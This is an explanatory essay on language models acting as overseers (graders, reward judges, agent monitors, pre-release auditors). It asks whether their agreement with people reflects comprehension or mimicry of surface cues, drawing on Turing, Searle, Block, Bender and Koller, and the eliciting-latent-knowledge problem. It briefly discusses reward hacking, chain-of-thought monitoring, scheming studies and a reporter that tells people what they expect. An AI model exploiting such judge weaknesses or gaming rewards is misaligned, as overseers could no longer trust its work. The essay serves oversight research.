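# Language Models as Overseers: Telling Comprehension from Behavioural Mimicry

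## Language models as overseers, and the argument for caution

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer first trains it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of writing, then trains it to follow instructions and answer questions. Training produces a large file of numbers, called weights, which the program uses to calculate a probability for each possible next piece of any input text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models.

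A language model can assess text as well as write it. Given a student's essay and a marking scheme, for example, it can return a mark out of ten. The model becomes an overseer when people use its verdicts on other outputs or actions to grade, approve or flag them, or to train the systems that produced them. A verdict may be a score, a label, a preference between two answers or an alarm. Researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that people give to these models, distinguishes judges, which produce their own evaluation, generally a number, from explainers, which put a decision in context for a person.

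Language models acting as overseers often reach the same verdicts as people. It is hard to tell whether this agreement means that a model understands what it judges, because nobody can directly observe how it reaches a verdict.

### From an item and a criterion to a verdict

An overseer receives an item and a criterion for judging it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) prints a typical set of instructions, which gives the model a user's question and two answers and asks it to choose the better one for its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The model must write an explanation and then answer A or B for the winner, or C for a tie. The instructions also warn against favouring an answer for its position on the page, its length or the name of the assistant that wrote it. These are surface cues, features that often accompany the property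 being judged (here, quality) but are not the property itself. People who write such warnings presumably have some reason to think these cues could sway the model.

In other formats, the overseer writes more text, or almost none. *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), a system that writes literature reviews automatically, uses Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B as its overseer. For each criterion, the model returns a whole-number score and an explanation. The five overseers in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), including Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 3 7B, are told to return only the letter A or B, without explaining their choice. The researchers get that letter and the probability the model assigned to it.

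### Four jobs

The most familiar use of language models as overseers is grading tests. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning in German law, uses GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, to mark answers to legal case problems. The model receives the task, a reference solution and the answer, always in that order, with no indication of who or what wrote the answer. The scoring scheme follows the steps that German law students learn: pose the legal question, define the term at issue, apply it to the facts, and conclude. A fixed rule then converts the total out of 100 to the German scale of 0 to 18 points. The researchers also compare some of these marks with those of several human graders and five other models.

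Overseers also supply the reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, something scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A short program can score a sum. It can't score advice or an essay, and there an overseer fills the gap. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) sets out a common way to do it. Each query *x* has a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight *w* for each. The overseer receives the query, the answer *o* and one criterion *k* at a time, and returns a verdict *z* of true or false. The reward is then

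$$r(x,o)=\frac{\sum_{k} w_k\,\mathbb{I}[z_k=\text{True}]}{\sum_{k}\max(w_k,0)}$$

where the symbol 𝕀 equals 1 for a true verdict and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric for medical advice gives weight 3 to a correct dose, 2 to a warning about side effects and −1 to needless jargon. An answer with the right dose, no warning and plenty of jargon earns (3 − 1)/5, or 0.4.

*MatrixReward* (2026) trains one Alibaba model, Qwen3-8B, on the verdicts of a larger one, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, using rubrics written by a third model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With 2,560 queries, eight answers to each and three passes through the set, the overseer has about 61,000 answers to judge. After training, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also judges the trained model's answers on the benchmarks that measure the result. If the overseer favours some surface cue, the trained model can learn that cue, and the overseer may then score it as progress on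 the benchmarks. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a related failure, reward hacking, as overfitting to a brittle rubric, in which the score rises but the work doesn't improve.

Language models also monitor agents, which are language models that act by running commands, editing files or calling other software. OpenAI monitors the coding agents it uses internally. The trade news site IT Brief UK described a version of the monitor that runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking. After a session ends, the monitor checks the record, including the agent's tool use and written reasoning, for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or company rules. Within 30 minutes it assigns a category and a severity level, and people review suspicious cases. Leaving a session unflagged is also a judgement, because a person may never read that session.

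Developers also use overseers to audit a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, reports an automated behavioural audit among the company's tests. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary, describes how Anthropic applied the method to an earlier model. An investigator model simulated situations by writing the target model's instructions and supplying the user's messages and the results of tool calls. It could also rewind the conversation to try another line. A separate judge model then scored the target on roughly 30 dimensions of behaviour. That audit ran to 2,300 sessions, drawn from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. Anthropic has also used an auditing agent on another developer's models.

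For the September release, Anthropic experimented with a further overseer. An instance of Claude Mythos 5, with access to many of the company's internal discussions, compared them with a near-final draft of the alignment assessment of another Claude model. Anthropic published the instance's opinion on whether the draft was fair. Anthropic's staff also read hundreds of transcripts themselves.

### Three ways in which the process is out of reach

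The overseer's internal deliberation is the computation that produces its verdict, whether or not any text describes it. A user who wants to check how the overseer reached a verdict can face three separate obstacles.

One problem is that the provider may hide the model's reasoning. Many current models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer; OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives GPT-5 Thinking as an example. The company that runs the model can withhold this text or pass on only a summary. A customer who uses the model as an overseer then sees the verdict, perhaps a rationale, and at most a summary of the chain of thought. The provider itself need not have this problem. OpenAI's monitor, for example, receives the reasoning of OpenAI's agents. In other cases, the model may not write out its reasoning at all. One of the rubrics in *Can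 We Trust This Evaluation?* includes an instruction to check the factual support "internally" before choosing. If the model outputs only a single letter, a reader can't tell whether it checked anything.

Even when we can read an overseer's written explanation, it may not be what produced the verdict. The output format in *Deep Academic Survey* puts the score before the rationale. Because a language model writes from left to right, the rationale can't have shaped the score, unless the same reasons appeared in an earlier chain of thought. Asking for the explanation first fixes this problem, but the model's computation may already favour one answer before the explanation begins.

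Training doesn't necessarily make an overseer's reasoning a true account of its verdict. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains an overseer with one reward for correctly formatted output and another for the content of its verdicts, but leaves its free-form reasoning unsupervised, so nothing at that stage rewards the reasoning for being true to the verdict. Grading the reasoning directly could make matters worse. OpenAI aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning because it expects that enough such pressure would make them less useful for monitoring. Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale or chain of thought reports what produced the verdict, and only experiments can measure it.

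As a model processes its input, it computes a vast set of numbers called activations, and anyone who holds the weights and runs the model can record all of them. In this respect a model is far more open to inspection than a human examiner. But it is hard to work out what the numbers mean. None of them is labelled "this answer contains an error", and a pattern that accompanies errors in one collection of texts may track something else in another, such as a hesitant tone. Anthropic includes analyses of activations in its pre-release assessment, but a customer who uses a closed model over the internet can't run them.

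### Comprehension and mimicry

Philosophers have argued for decades about what understanding is, but someone deciding whether to rely on an overseer can start with a narrower, testable definition. In this sense, an overseer shows comprehension if its verdicts depend on the property it is supposed to judge, such as correctness, honesty or harm, and continue to do so in unfamiliar cases. It shows behavioural mimicry if its verdicts match a competent judge's in familiar cases because they follow surface cues or predict what such a judge would say.

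Three people can mark arithmetic homework in different ways and, in most weeks, give much the same marks. The first marks with comprehension, working through every sum and ticking the right answers. The second follows surface cues, ticking tidy pages with plenty of working because the tidy pupils in this class are usually right. The third is a classroom assistant who has sat beside the teacher for years and can predict, page by page, what the teacher will tick.

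The marks differ in unusual cases. If a tidy pupil misreads the question, the marker who goes by tidiness marks a wrong answer as correct. If the teacher works from a faulty answer key, the assistant reproduces the teacher's mistakes exactly. The assistant is harder to catch, because the obvious check is to compare the marks with the teacher's, and the assistant's marks match those closely.

A language model could plausibly learn both kinds of mimicry. Its training text contains many patterns that link style to quality, and some overseers are trained directly on other judges' verdicts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, several frontier models score each sample answer against the rubric, and a smaller overseer is rewarded for matching their median score on each criterion. The overseer may still learn to check answers this way, because if the frontier models' verdicts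 are mostly right, checking may be the best available way to match them.

On this definition comprehension comes in degrees and varies by subject. An overseer might have it for sums and lack it for honesty.

### The argument

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* that when models produce outputs like those of people, "the similarity concerns results, not the process". They had six models (GPT-4o mini, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick, all since superseded) rate news outlets as reliable or unreliable, and compared the ratings with those of professional assessors. They call the danger "epistemia", the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification. For overseers in general, the argument runs as follows.

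1. Human-like verdicts, with human-like reasons attached, lead people to infer comprehension.
2. Behavioural mimicry can produce the same verdicts and the same reasons.
3. Nobody can directly observe the process behind a verdict to see whether it is comprehension or mimicry.
4. Comprehension and mimicry come apart in unfamiliar cases, which are often the cases that oversight is for.
5. Agreement with people in familiar cases therefore does not by itself justify relying on an overseer.

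The conclusion rules out only one kind of justification for trusting a given overseer, which may still comprehend perfectly well. It also doesn't depend on the claim about what people infer (step 1), which explains why a user might not think to look further. Theories of what behaviour can reveal bear on that claim, as would studies of how readers respond to a fluent explanation.

Agreement studies measure how closely overseers' verdicts match people's, but they can't show whether mimicry explains the match (step 2). Controlled edits are better suited to that. A researcher makes an answer longer or more confident without changing its correctness, or plants an error and changes nothing else, then checks whether the verdict changes. A blunter test is to withhold the item being judged. If the verdict is the same with and without the item, the overseer didn't need the item to reach it. Loru and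 colleagues ran one version of this test, in which they gave a model an outlet's web address but none of its content.

Technical progress could weaken step 3, the claim that the process is hidden, more than any other step. Experiments on rationales test how far a model's written reasons can substitute for direct observation, and measurements of activations test whether researchers can study the process without relying on the text. As long as the claim holds, it also limits what critics can conclude, because suspicious-looking reasons are no better proof of mimicry than sensible ones are of comprehension. Loru and colleagues suggest that models may rely on associations between words where people would reason from context, and part of their evidence is the keywords that the models gave as grounds for their ratings. They rightly call this evidence indirect, since the stated grounds may not be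 what determined the ratings.

Comprehension and mimicry lead to different results in unfamiliar cases (step 4) almost by definition. How often such cases arise, and how much they matter, depends on the job. The evidence to look for is tests with items edited to be unusual, and reports from overseers in use. An overseer that marks the same kind of exam every year may seldom meet an unfamiliar case, so a long record of agreement with human examiners is good evidence that it will keep marking well. Such a record is less helpful for an audit before release. Anthropic says that its behavioural audit has relatively thin coverage of situations with several agents and of very long tasks, and that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise well. An overseer can have little or no record of agreement on behaviours that rare.

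## Can behaviour show comprehension, and does an overseer need it?

Long before any machine could hold a conversation, philosophers argued about whether a machine's answers could show understanding. Some of their arguments concern only whether the machine has a mind. Others bear on whether an overseer's good verdicts so far give reason to expect good verdicts in new cases, which its user needs to know.

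### Turing's test and the oral examination

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the correct identification after five minutes.

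Current language models routinely pass the test. Even Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), severe critics of the models, accept this in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. People still disagree about what passing shows.

One objection came from a Professor Jefferson, who held in 1949 that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it has felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could know that anyone else thinks, and that in daily life we settle for "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He then described a simpler version of the game, which examiners already used to find out whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the candidate has written a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether a spring day would do as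 well, and the candidate answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan, but the candidate says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the candidate answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one.

An oral examination is more useful for testing overseers than Turing's imitation game. The examiner changes one word and asks what follows, and each question depends on the last answer, so the candidate can't have prepared for them all. Someone checking an overseer can likewise change one thing in an answer the overseer has judged and ask for a new verdict. The imitation game measures resemblance to a person, but Turing conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and yet is very different from what people do. Similarly, an overseer could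 mark every sum correctly without passing for a human teacher.

### The Chinese room and the lookup table

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), by the philosopher John Searle, discusses a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one kind of story, a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. If asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although the story didn't say so. Supporters claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

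Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English for matching some shapes with others. He follows the rules and hands back strings of symbols. The people outside take these for answers to their questions, and can't tell them from a native speaker's. They also ask him about stories in English, which he answers equally well. He understands the English stories but not the Chinese ones. He concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because in the Chinese case he runs one and understands nothing.

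The best-known response, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But a person can carry out every step of a calculation without grasping what it is about, so his not understanding Chinese doesn't settle whether the process he is running amounts to understanding. Searle complains that the systems reply assumes its conclusion, but his own argument does too, since it relies on the intuition that nothing in the room understands Chinese.

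Whoever is right, the room answers just as well. Searle stipulates that its answers match a native speaker's, so if people used it to mark Chinese essays, its marks would be as good as a native speaker's. The room therefore has comprehension in the working sense. The argument bears on whether the room has a mind, not on whether it is reliable. *Other Bodies, Other Minds* makes a similar distinction in its abstract, which accepts that even a test of everything a person can do, in action as well as conversation, could not guarantee a mind. In practice, unlike with the room, nobody can stipulate that a real overseer's rules work for every question.

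The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), also compares two systems with the same outward abilities, but makes the inner workings of one as stupid as possible. He imagines programmers who list every conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which one party's replies all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might give the ones his Aunt Bertha would give. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each new remark, it repeats the search using the whole conversation so far. The machine converses as sensibly as Aunt Bertha but has, he writes, "the intelligence of a toaster", since all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers. He compares the machine with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to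 the other.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. But could there be such a machine? He puts the difficulty himself, using an estimate that English has about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of 20 words. Suppose that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense and that an hour's conversation takes 100. The number of possible conversations is then

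$$(10^{15})^{100}=10^{1500}$$

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. His main reply is that he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible answers, and a definition fails if anyone can so much as conceive of a counterexample.

The size matters much more to someone faced with an actual machine. Qwen3.5-397B, the overseer in *Deep Academic Survey*, has about 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> weights, too few to store a verdict for every essay a student might write. If the model keeps judging new essays well, it must be calculating its verdicts from features that many essays share. Success on a wide range of unforeseen cases is therefore some evidence about the process, even when we can't inspect the model's internals. Block considers a definition of intelligence, drawn from the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, that requires sensible answers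 without an explosive search through possibilities. He fairly points out that anyone who adds this condition has conceded that the internal process matters.

The arithmetic does not rule out an overseer that relies on surface cues, because a surface cue is also a feature that many essays share and takes hardly any storage. The rule "approve whatever is carefully worded" fits on one line. Block suggests that a machine might do as well as most people with a fairly small set of stored conversations and a bag of tricks. An overseer could work the same way, using remembered answers for well-known exam questions and surface cues for the rest. To tell that mixture from comprehension, a tester needs new items in which the cues conflict with the property being judged.

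### The octopus

Searle and Block both grant the machine perfect answers. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a model that learns from text alone would never get that far ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding). They distinguish form, the marks or sounds of a language, from meaning, which links the forms to something outside language. In their notation meaning is a relation

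$$M\subseteq E\times I$$

made up of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent that a speaker can use it to convey. To understand is to recover *i* from *e*. A model whose training text contains only the *e* has, they argue, no way to learn the pairs.

"Climbing towards NLU" describes two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus can't connect "coconut" or "rope" with any object, but B used to be encouraging about messages with similar wording, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!"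 Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus fails to help.

The octopus produces its reply about the catapult, which evaluates a design, by predicting what B would say about similarly worded messages. A accepts the reply because A, in Bender and Koller's words, "does all the work" of giving it meaning. Someone who reads an overseer's encouraging comments may be giving them meaning in much the same way.

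Unlike the Chinese room, the octopus thought experiment leads to a prediction that could turn out wrong. Bender and Koller supported it with experiments on BERT, a Google language model from 2018. BERT had done surprisingly well at a task about the reasoning behind arguments, but its score fell to chance when Niven and Kao added altered examples, each with one part negated, so that particular words no longer gave away the answer. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT's success at deciding whether one sentence follows from another depended on how many words the two shared, and it did much worse than chance on items built to defeat that shortcut. These results show the kind of behavioural mimicry that matters for an overseer, but they come from a model that is now very old. When Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, an OpenAI model of the same period, it replied "You're not going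 to get away with this!", whereas present-day chatbots give sensible advice about bears.

There are two good replies to the argument in principle. The first is that text contains a great deal of information about the world its writers lived in. A model that predicts the next line of a repair manual, a chess commentary or a murder mystery may do best by keeping track of the machine, the board or the suspects. The original argument shows only that the training text never pairs a word with the object it refers to, which doesn't rule this out. The second reply is that overseers no longer fit the premise. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, but developers now also train models on people's ratings, on images, and on whether a program runs correctly. Bender and Koller also imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, with no examples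 of what any program does when it runs. Training that rewards working code supplies some of that missing information.

The octopus thought experiment is therefore a good reason to test an overseer on subjects where wording is a poor guide to the facts, but it gives little support for predicting that every overseer will fail.

### If the right abilities are understanding

Many philosophers would say that these thought experiments leave out what understanding is. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, meaning what causes it and how it affects behaviour and other mental states. On this view, pain is the state that injury causes and that makes us wince and want it to stop. Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, notes that cognitive scientists often describe the mind as the brain's software, and software can run on more than one kind of hardware.

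In its simplest form, the view is that understanding is a pattern of abilities. Someone understands long division if she can do new sums, find the mistake in a wrong one, explain why a step is there and notice when the method doesn't apply. On this view, nothing more is needed. Block's machine is a problem for this simple form because it has the conversational abilities but apparently not the understanding. A functionalist who also requires the right internal causes can readily deny that the machine understands, because its stored lines don't interact as beliefs do. For example, no line about Christmas helps to produce a line about winter.

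Block has doubts about functionalism, but he agrees with its supporters that a mind can work differently from ours and still be intelligent. If we met Martians who talked, traded and made films much as we do, and then found that their minds worked on quite different principles, he says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent for that reason. Similarly, if an overseer model checks proofs differently from a mathematician, its user has grounds for complaint only if that way of checking will approve a bad proof.

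The working definition of comprehension takes from functionalism the idea that dependence is what counts, and leaves open whether a model has experiences or means anything by what it writes. A functionalist may think this definition settles too little, and Searle may think it settles nothing, but a hospital can still use it to choose a system for checking discharge letters.

### Judgements without judging

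A December 2025 essay by Quattrociocchi and colleagues argues that language models produce judgements without judging, however good the results look. It develops the idea of "epistemia" from Loru and colleagues' study of news ratings, which Quattrociocchi also worked on. The essay says that a model writes by taking a random walk through a network of words, choosing each next word according to learned probabilities. On this account, some continuations are more likely than others, but nothing in the process separates true ones from false ones.

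The essay compares human judgement with a model's output at seven stages and finds a difference, or "fault line", at each. The last column below adds what each difference could mean for someone using an overseer.

| Fault line | The claimed difference | What it could mean for an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | People start from perception and social contact, models from text | The text may leave out something the case turns on |
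| Parsing | People take in a situation; models split text into pieces | Spelling or layout may sway the verdict |
| Experience | People draw on remembered events and an early grasp of objects and minds; models draw on statistical associations | Subjects that people seldom write about may go badly |
| Motivation | People have emotions and goals; models have none of their own | Probably little, if the marking is right |
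| Causality | People reason about causes; models rely on correlations | The verdict may follow the usual signs of an error instead of the error |
| Metacognition | People notice their own doubt and can withhold judgement; models can't | Stated confidence may mean nothing |
| Value | People have something at stake and answer for their judgements; models don't | Someone else must answer for a wrong verdict |

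The random walk is the weakest part of the case. Any process that writes one word after another fits that description, and so would a person dictating a letter if we knew the probabilities. In the essay's formula, the probability of the next word depends on everything written so far. A model computes the probabilities from that text through a very long calculation, and calling the process a random walk doesn't describe what happens in that calculation. For instance, a model that only predicts the next word might put a high probability on the right digit after "4,817 + 2,596 =" by using something that works like addition or by relying on similar-looking sums.

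A functionalist can also ask what would count as evidence of comprehension. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite tests in which models did much worse on unfamiliar or hypothetical causal questions, and reasonably take the drop as a strong sign that models lack causal models of the world. But if failing these tests counts against causal reasoning, passing them should count at least a little in its favour. They leave hardly any room for this, because they argue that epistemia follows from how the systems are built and persists even when the systems' output is accurate and their confidence matches their accuracy well. Yet they end by calling for new tests of whether conclusions change when the facts change, whether they hold up once familiar correlations break, and whether a system refrains from judging when it should. These are good tests, but they are still tests of behaviour, and it isn't clear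 what passing them could show if the systems' design already determines the answer.

Some of the disagreements are empirical. The essay says that models "lack metacognition entirely" and that phrases such as "I'm not sure" are only words, with no internal signal of confidence behind them. Researchers can measure whether models make more errors when they use such phrases, and whether a model's activations carry information about its own mistakes. A model must output something, but its designer can allow "cannot tell" as an answer.

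The value fault line is the most defensible. A human examiner can lose her job for passing a dangerous driver, but a model overseer has no job to lose, so responsibility has to rest with the people who installed it. The essay also argues that a finished, fluent answer makes it easy for the recipient to skip checking it. This point doesn't depend on any theory of mind, since the same thing can happen with an overseer that comprehends perfectly well.

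### How easily people see understanding

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist. It searched for key words and replied with stock phrases. For example, it replied to a remark about a frightened father with a question about what else came to mind about him. Block says the program was very simple, at two hundred lines, and recalls that Weizenbaum's secretary asked Weizenbaum to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

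Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite a mock trial in which jurors found the more confident witnesses more credible and more expert. Among people, fluency and confidence are fairly good signs of knowledge, but a language model can produce both just as easily when it is wrong. This supports the first step of the argument for caution, that human-like verdicts and reasons lead people to infer comprehension.

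Researchers can also read too much into behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, compares recent studies of "scheming" by AI systems (the covert pursuit of goals that their developers don't share) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". She seemed to have invented a phrase, but the researchers, who had raised her almost as their child, noted down the most impressive moments without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace began with the same hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim. He then reviewed videos of every session and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", at sixteen signs, was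 a repeated request for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar habits in research on scheming. In one chess study, researchers counted making an unexpected move as hacking the game, though the move might just have been a bad one. In another study, researchers asked models whether a transcript came from an evaluation, found that the models could often tell, and called this "evaluation awareness". The critics answer that an image classifier can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

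Claims about overseers are prone to the same mistake. A model that can sort honest transcripts from deceptive ones may be relying on something simpler than an understanding of deception, such as a difference in tone between the two sets. To claim that it understands deception, researchers need to identify such explanations and run a comparison that could rule them out. A few rationales chosen because they look perceptive can't do that. The people who label the transcripts can also read too much into them. If they mistake confusion for scheming, an overseer that makes the same error will be scored as correct.

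The duller explanation isn't always right, however. An overseer that catches errors in algebra, contract law and French grammar, in familiar styles and odd ones, would need a separate trick for each, and at some point it is simpler to suppose that it checks the content. Summerfield and colleagues say they don't want to dismiss the possibility of scheming, but they want evidence that could count for or against it. They also consider the objection that the danger is too great to wait for such evidence, and reply that the size of a danger shouldn't change how anyone interprets the data. It can still change what people do, so a company may keep a human reviewer because an undetected error would be terrible, without claiming to know that the overseer lacks comprehension.

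### The case for trusting a track record

Perhaps none of this matters as long as the overseer is right. In the theory of knowledge, reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it generally yields true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Most people can't explain how they recognise a friend's face, but they are still entitled to trust that recognition.

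Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended the idea to scientific computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). A single simulation result may rest on more steps of calculation than anyone could follow. Durán and Formanek argue that scientists can still have good grounds for trusting the result without following the whole calculation, a view they call computational reliabilism. Scientists can check the program, compare its output with measurements, test whether the result holds when the assumptions change, look at how well similar methods have worked before, and draw on the judgement of experts.

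The reliabilist can add that we employ human examiners, referees and judges even though their deliberation is hidden too. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the evidence for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No one gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Position had swayed the shoppers, and the same surface cue worries people who use language models as judges. Nisbett and Wilson argued that when people explain their choices, they often report a plausible theory of why someone would choose that way rather than what happened in their heads.

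The comparison with human judges is fair, and it shows that hidden deliberation alone doesn't make an overseer unfit. But we have other reasons to trust human judges. We know from centuries of experience when people tend to judge badly, such as late in the day or when a relative is involved, and institutions guard against these weaknesses with second markers, appeals and conflict-of-interest rules. New examiners resemble earlier ones closely enough for that experience to apply to them too. A new model may make mistakes that no examiner makes, and its successor may make different ones a few months later. Two hundred copies of one model also share the same blind spots, whereas those of two hundred examiners differ and partly cancel out.

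The main reply to the reliabilist is that a track record covers only cases like those in it, and that knowing how the process works shows how far the record extends. A mercury thermometer might give perfect readings in London for a century and still be useless on the coldest days in Siberia, because mercury freezes at about −39 °C. Nobody could learn this from the London readings, but anyone who knows how the thermometer works could predict it.

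### Two judges who both score 90 per cent

The same thing can happen with an overseer. Suppose there are 100 answers, half of them right, and that 45 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones are carefully worded. One judge approves every carefully worded answer and rejects the rest, so 90 of its verdicts are correct. Another judge checks the content but makes a random error one time in ten. On average, it also approves 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and so also gives 90 correct verdicts.

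Each judge approves half the answers, misses five errors and rejects five good answers, so any measure of agreement calculated from these totals will be the same for both.

Now suppose every answer is carefully worded, perhaps because the writers have all started using the same editing software, but half are still wrong.

| | Correct verdicts, original answers | Correct verdicts, all carefully worded | Errors caught, original answers | Errors caught, all carefully worded |
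|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that follows wording | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 45 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Judge that checks content | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

The first judge approves everything. It scores 50 per cent, which a coin would manage, and catches no errors at all. The second judge is unaffected. In general, if *a* is the share of answers in which wording and correctness agree, and *e* is the second judge's rate of error, then

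$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{wording}}=a,\qquad \text{accuracy}_{\text{content}}=1-e$$

The first score depends on the set of answers, and it stays at 90 per cent only while *a* stays at 90 per cent. The second score depends on the judge.

A careful researcher could have found the difference in the original 100 answers. Wording and correctness disagree in ten of them. The judge that follows wording gets all ten wrong, while the judge that checks content gets about nine right. But the researcher would have to think of checking wording first, and would then have only ten answers as evidence. If a judge follows a cue that nobody has thought of, its record appears to show no problem. Researchers who study moral competence call this general difficulty the facsimile problem.

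Using the overseer can itself cause the change. If its verdicts are used as the reward in training and it favours careful wording, the trained model will produce more carefully worded answers, whether or not they are right, and *a* will fall. The overseer's good record from before training is therefore least reliable where developers use its verdicts most heavily.

The reliabilist can accept all this, because nothing in the example requires a mind, and the problem can be fixed by also testing the judge on answers whose wording and content disagree. Durán and Formanek already ask for more than a tally of past successes. The two sides then nearly agree, since a judge that stays accurate across every relevant kind of case has comprehension in the working sense. Whether an overseer needs comprehension depends on how much its cases will change. If the work stays the same, a judge that follows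 a cue is good enough, provided someone occasionally checks that the cue still predicts the property being judged. But when an overseer grades the output of a model in training, or watches agents do things no agent has done before, its verdicts have to depend on the property itself.

### The human simulator

Rewarding the overseer whenever its verdict matches a person's may not train it to have that dependence. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains why. It describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show after a series of actions, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted pictures look good. Some of those actions would tamper with the camera so that it shows a pleasant scene whatever is really happening. The numbers inside the prediction model may encode the tampering,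 since the model needs that information to predict the picture, but the people watching see only the picture.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes adding a reporter, a component that reads the prediction model's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" To train it, people collect cases, answer the questions themselves, and reward the reporter for giving the same answers. Two very different reporters could do well in this training. A direct translator works out what the activations represent and reports it, while a human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the pictures.

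Write *t*(*x*) for the true answer in case *x*, *h*(*x*) for the person's answer and *r*(*x*) for the reporter's. Training on a set *D* of *n* cases pushes down the share of disagreements with the person:

$$L(r)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbb{I}[r(x)\neq h(x)]$$

A perfect human simulator has *r* = *h*, so its loss is zero, while a perfect direct translator has *r* = *t*, so its loss is the share of cases in which the person is wrong. The two reporters have the same loss if the people who supplied the answers made no mistakes, and the simulator has the lower loss if they made any. More data of the same kind, or more careful data, can't give the translator the lower loss, because even perfect answers only produce a tie. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a popular account of the problem on Astral Codex Ten, says that this sort of training gives a system no reason to favour either telling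 the truth or telling people what they think is true.

Which reporter training produces then depends on something else, such as which is easier to find, and that may well be the simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The reasoning is that a simulator ignores whatever a person couldn't see, so its answers shouldn't change when those hidden details do. The review counters that a simulator could use the hidden details as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary as much as required and still not report the facts.

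The classroom assistant who predicts the teacher's ticks is a human simulator, and an overseer trained on other judges' verdicts may be one too. To find out, a tester needs cases where the truth is known independently and a typical judge would get it wrong, such as a proof with a planted error that most readers would miss. An overseer that reports the facts should object to the proof, while one that simulates ordinary readers should accept it. A tester can't build such cases for questions that nobody can settle independently, and Christiano and colleagues presented the problem as open.

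## Studies that compare model verdicts with human verdicts

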